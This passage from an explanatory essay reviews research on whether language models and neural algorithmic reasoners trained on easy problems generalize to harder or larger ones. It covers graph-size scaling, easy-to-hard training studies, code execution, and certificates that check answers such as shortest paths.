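General-purpose reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also lose accuracy as graphs grow. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, gave such models nine kinds of problem on pieces of real networks, such as road maps and airline routes. Most models got fewer than half the problems right on graphs of more than 120 nodes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered each problem several times, and its most common answer was right for 49% of problems on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, 38% at 51 to 80, 28% at 81 to 120 and 14% at 121 to 160.

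Part of this loss comes from the length of the text, since accuracy also fell when Zhang and colleagues described the same graph in more words. They attribute the errors to mistakes in single steps, forgotten parts of the graph and redundant reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their training wasn't restricted to small graphs, so the study measures how accuracy changes with graph size but doesn't isolate how well models trained only on easy problems do on hard ones.

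Changing how a problem is written can hurt a model's performance as much as making the problem larger. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems such as preparing a dish, where some steps must wait for others and the rest can happen at the same time. The shortest possible total time is the longest path through a graph of the steps. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as code, then trained models on one version and tested them on all three. Models trained on graphs or code did well on that version but often failed to use the same procedure in ordinary language.

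The order of training also mattered. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 78.2% on the ordinary-language problems after training on graphs and then on language. The same amount of training on language alone gave 69.8%, and language followed by graphs gave 43.1%. So a model that has mastered a procedure in the form that is easy to label may not apply it in the form that people use.

### Easy questions and hard questions

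Researchers have also tested the inference on ordinary exam questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one with no examples, one with easy examples and one with hard examples. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

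If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do.

With about ten solved examples in the prompt, the language model Llama 2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on four sets of questions, covering school science, university science, trivia and arithmetic word problems. It recovered less when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On university questions, it recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

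These results support training on easy examples when hard ones are expensive or full of errors. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust a model's answers to hard questions, because the measure is relative. In the invented example above, the model recovers most of the gap but still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong.

Ten examples also can't teach a model university physics, and Hase and colleagues believe that they draw out knowledge the model already has from its earlier training on large amounts of text. That text included plenty of hard material written by people who understood it, and Hase and colleagues could not rule out that it also included some of the test questions. A neural algorithmic reasoner starts with no such knowledge, and no model would have it for a problem that nobody has solved, which is where the inference matters most.

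In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied solving problems and judging solutions separately. They used competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, and supplied correct answers only for levels 1 to 3. They trained one model on these easier problems to write solutions and another, an evaluator, to score each step of a solution. The evaluator could then score attempts at level 4 and 5 problems, and the first model could learn from those scores.

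The table gives accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters, trained from two sets of worked solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

| Training | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, copying solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K, then learning from the evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath, copying solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath, then learning from the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |

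Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, so learning from the evaluator added about seven correct hard answers in one case and three in the other. A lack of hard answers in training doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because a model trained to imitate solutions from all five levels of MetaMath scored only 13.7% on the hard problems.

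The evaluator was more useful for choosing between solutions. A larger model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and each solution's vote was weighted by the evaluator's score. This gave 52.5% accuracy over all five levels, compared with 43% to 46% for plain majority votes over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues report that the weighted vote's advantage was larger on hard problems, and conclude that the ability to judge solutions carries over from easy to hard problems better than the ability to write them. But the evaluator can pick out a correct solution only if the larger model has written one.

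Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models instead of from school grades. They used a formula from educational testing in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

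The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 12% when difficulty is two units higher. Kordi and colleagues fitted ability and difficulty values to six sets of questions, divided each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained a model on one level and tested it on the rest.

Training helped most on difficulty levels close to the one used for training, and less on levels further away. On levels far from it, some models did worse than before the training. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

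Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies looked more favourable because they used only two or three broad levels, which overlapped in how hard they were for a model. The disagreement may also have other causes. The models in the later study had already learned to follow instructions, so there was less hidden knowledge for a few examples to draw out. Some training sets had only about 120 questions per level. Some questions that nearly every model gets wrong may also have a wrong answer key.

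Training on easy data can also let a model follow the wrong cue. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. The easy training statements were about which of two numbers was larger. The hard task was to pick which of two solutions to an arithmetic word problem was correct.

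Canavan and colleagues then made one of the two solutions, chosen at random, stand out by having a character in the prompt agree with it, or by giving it extra punctuation or a different tense. None of the methods they tested stayed reliable, including several that use no labels. The easy data could not have prevented this, because a statement about two numbers contains no character to agree with, which is the same gap as in the bridges task.

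Another test mixed arithmetic problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would assign high confidence to the arithmetic and low confidence to the opinions, but no method did so reliably. Combining labels from easy problems with methods that need no labels helped only partly.

### How "hard" differs from "large"

Evidence from neural algorithmic reasoners bears most directly on long problems made of familiar steps, such as a long calculation or a plan with many parts. A list of 64 numbers is larger than a list of 16, but sorting it requires no new kind of step. The evidence gives little indication of whether a model can acquire a new idea, which some hard problems require. A university physics question may be shorter than a school one and still depend on ideas that the school question never uses.

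The studies of exam questions mix differences in size with other differences in difficulty. Hase and colleagues defined difficulty by school grade in some tests and by the number of reasoning steps in others. When they fine-tuned the model instead of giving it examples in the prompt, the results were good except on arithmetic word problems. The easy problems in that test took two or three steps and the hard ones took six to eleven, which is close to a difference in size.

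Human ideas of difficulty are also a poor guide to which problems are hard for a model. Kordi and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.49) between the number of steps in an arithmetic word problem and its difficulty for models, but almost none (−0.08) on competition mathematics. Sorting problems into "easy enough to check" and "too hard to check" may therefore not match the model's strengths and weaknesses, and a problem that looks only slightly harder to a person could be far beyond what the model can do.

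Larger inputs are in one respect an easier test than questions that are hard in other ways, because every label is certain. Still, language models won't necessarily do worse on those other questions, because they have knowledge from their earlier training that a small graph network lacks.

### Writing and running a program

A language model can write a program and let a computer run it instead of carrying out the algorithm itself. CLRS-Text excluded this because the textbook algorithms appear in many public programs and a model may simply recall one.

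*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 tasks, some of them from CLRS-30. The models scored 17.2% when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its result in words, and 48.8% when a computer ran the program they wrote. Writing a program made almost no difference unless a computer ran it, and the advantage of running it grew on harder tasks.

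This fits the evidence on repeated steps. Ordinary code carries out its ten-thousandth step as exactly as its first, and it adds large numbers as reliably as small ones. Using a program therefore removes two reasons why a method that works on easy problems might fail on hard ones. But the program may still follow the wrong rule. Among the programs that failed, 70% ran normally and gave a wrong answer, while the others had faulty syntax, crashed or took too long.

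The absolute scores are hard to interpret because every method, even those that used code, scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting tasks. Models that can write programs can normally write a sorting program, so the zeros more likely reflect how the answers were described or scored than a lack of ability.

Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on a smaller set of 350 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% when it reasoned in words, 41.4% when it worked through its own program and 54.0% when a computer ran the program. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but each score leaves out answers that the testers' software could not read. The 77.5% covers only 138 of the 350 problems, while the 52.7% covers 330. If every missing answer counted as wrong, Claude would score 31% when a computer ran the program and 50% when it reasoned in words. The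 GPT-5.4 comparison is more reliable, because running the program would still score higher, at 50% against 43%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

### Checking an answer without knowing it

For some problems, a short test proves that an answer is right even if nobody knew the answer beforehand, so we can trust the answer without trusting the network that produced it. Computer scientists call the information that makes such a test possible a certificate.

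Shortest paths are a good example. Suppose a map has five places, S, A, B, C and D, joined by seven two-way roads:

| Road | S–A | S–B | A–B | A–C | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A network outputs distances from S of 0 for S itself, 2 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 8 for D. It also outputs a tree of best routes, in which D points to C, C to B, B to A and A to S. Two tests determine whether the distances are right.

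**No road can shorten a distance.** For every road of length $w$ between places $u$ and $v$, the claimed distances must satisfy

$$d_v \le d_u + w \quad\text{and}\quad d_u \le d_v + w$$

In other words, the two distances can't differ by more than the length of the road:

| Road | Difference in distance | Length | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A | 2 | 2 | yes |
| S–B | 4 | 5 | yes |
| A–B | 2 | 2 | yes |
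| A–C | 3 | 6 | yes |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B–D | 4 | 5 | yes |
| C–D | 3 | 3 | yes |

**Every road in the tree is tight**, meaning that the distance to a place equals the distance to the place it points to plus the length of the road between them. Here $2 = 0 + 2$, $4 = 2 + 2$, $5 = 4 + 1$ and $8 = 5 + 3$, so all four roads are tight.

Together the tests prove the answer. Consider any route from S to D. The claimed distance starts at 0 and can't rise by more than the length of each road along the way, so the claimed 8 is no longer than any possible route. Tightness shows that following the pointers back from D gives a real route of exactly length 8. A distance that no route can beat and that one route achieves must be the shortest. (The roads must have positive lengths, so that the pointers always lead closer to S and can't go round in a circle.)

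Each test catches errors that the other misses. If the network instead routed D through B and output a distance of 9, the tree would still be tight, since $9 = 4 + 5$, but the road from C would give a shorter distance, $5 + 3 = 8$. If it kept D's pointer to C and output 7, no road would shorten the distance, but the tree would no longer be tight, because $5 + 3$ is not 7.

A CLRS-30 network returns only pointers, not distances. The tester can confirm that the pointers all lead back to the start, add up the edge lengths along them to get the distances, and then check whether any edge would shorten one. On a SALSA-CLRS graph of 1,600 nodes, this means checking at most about 12,000 edges. The test also accepts any tree of shortest routes, whereas the benchmark can mark an equally good route as wrong.

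Sorting is even simpler to check. The output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the elements of the input. For the input [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the output [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] is in ascending order but repeats 4 and omits 5. If the output is a set of pointers, the tester follows them from the largest element. The answer is right if the values never rise and the path visits every element once before it stops. Checking the order of 64 elements takes 63 comparisons.

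Several other tasks have similar checks:

| Task | What to check |
|---|---|
| Binary search | The target value lies between the chosen element and the one before it |
| Topological sorting | Every edge leads from an earlier node to a later one, and every node appears once |
| Maximal independent set | No two chosen nodes are neighbours, and every other node has a chosen neighbour |
| Minimum spanning tree | The chosen edges join all nodes without a cycle, and each edge left out is at least as heavy as every edge on the cycle it would complete |

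Proving whether an edge is a bridge requires more information than the usual answer contains. Suppose the edge 3–4 joins two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. We can prove that 3–4 is a bridge by splitting the nodes into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and confirming that no other edge crosses the split. Adding the edge 1–6 creates the route 3–1–6–4, which proves that 3–4 is no longer a bridge. A network that returns only "bridge" or "not a bridge" doesn't provide the split or the route.

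The tester can still check one edge by removing it and searching for another path between its endpoints. This check would have exposed the mistakes in the bridges test immediately. However, checking every edge efficiently takes about as much work as finding all the bridges with ordinary code.

The same objection applies more widely. A computer can sort a list or find a shortest path almost as quickly as it can check one, so nobody needs a network and a certificate for those tasks alone. Certificates become valuable when finding an answer is much harder than checking it, as with a timetable that must satisfy thousands of conditions. A model can then use even an unreliable method to propose answers, because the check rejects the wrong ones.

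### Where no cheap check exists

It is often easy to check that an answer is valid but hard to check that it is the best. Multiplying a 10×30 matrix, a 30×5 matrix and a 5×60 matrix takes 4,500 number multiplications if you multiply the first two matrices first, and 27,000 if you multiply the last two first. Those are the only possible orders for three matrices, but 16 matrices have 9,694,845, and a proposed order doesn't prove that the rest are worse. The textbook method finds the best order without listing them all, but using it to check an answer means solving the problem again.

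That is still practical for matrix chains, but it may not be for NP-hard problems. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks is to find the size of the largest group of nodes in which every pair is joined. If a model answers "12" and lists the 12 nodes, anyone can confirm that such a group exists by checking 66 pairs. But no known short test shows, for every graph, that there is no group of 13. A computer can search all the possibilities on small graphs, but that search can become impossible on large ones. There may then be no correct label to train on and no way to confirm that the model's answer is the maximum.

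Many questions outside mathematics have no agreed test even for whether an answer is valid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks whose results people find hard to judge. One of its conditions for training on a substitute task is that the substitute must be tightly coupled to the real task, and must stay so when the model moves from training to use. For the networks that lost accuracy on larger graphs, this coupling held in training but not in use.

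One response is to divide a task into parts that people can check, then combine their verdicts. This works perfectly for a shortest-path certificate, because any error in the answer must show up at an individual road. Research arguments rarely divide so cleanly, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says it is unclear whether existing proposals of this kind work for the tasks it discusses.
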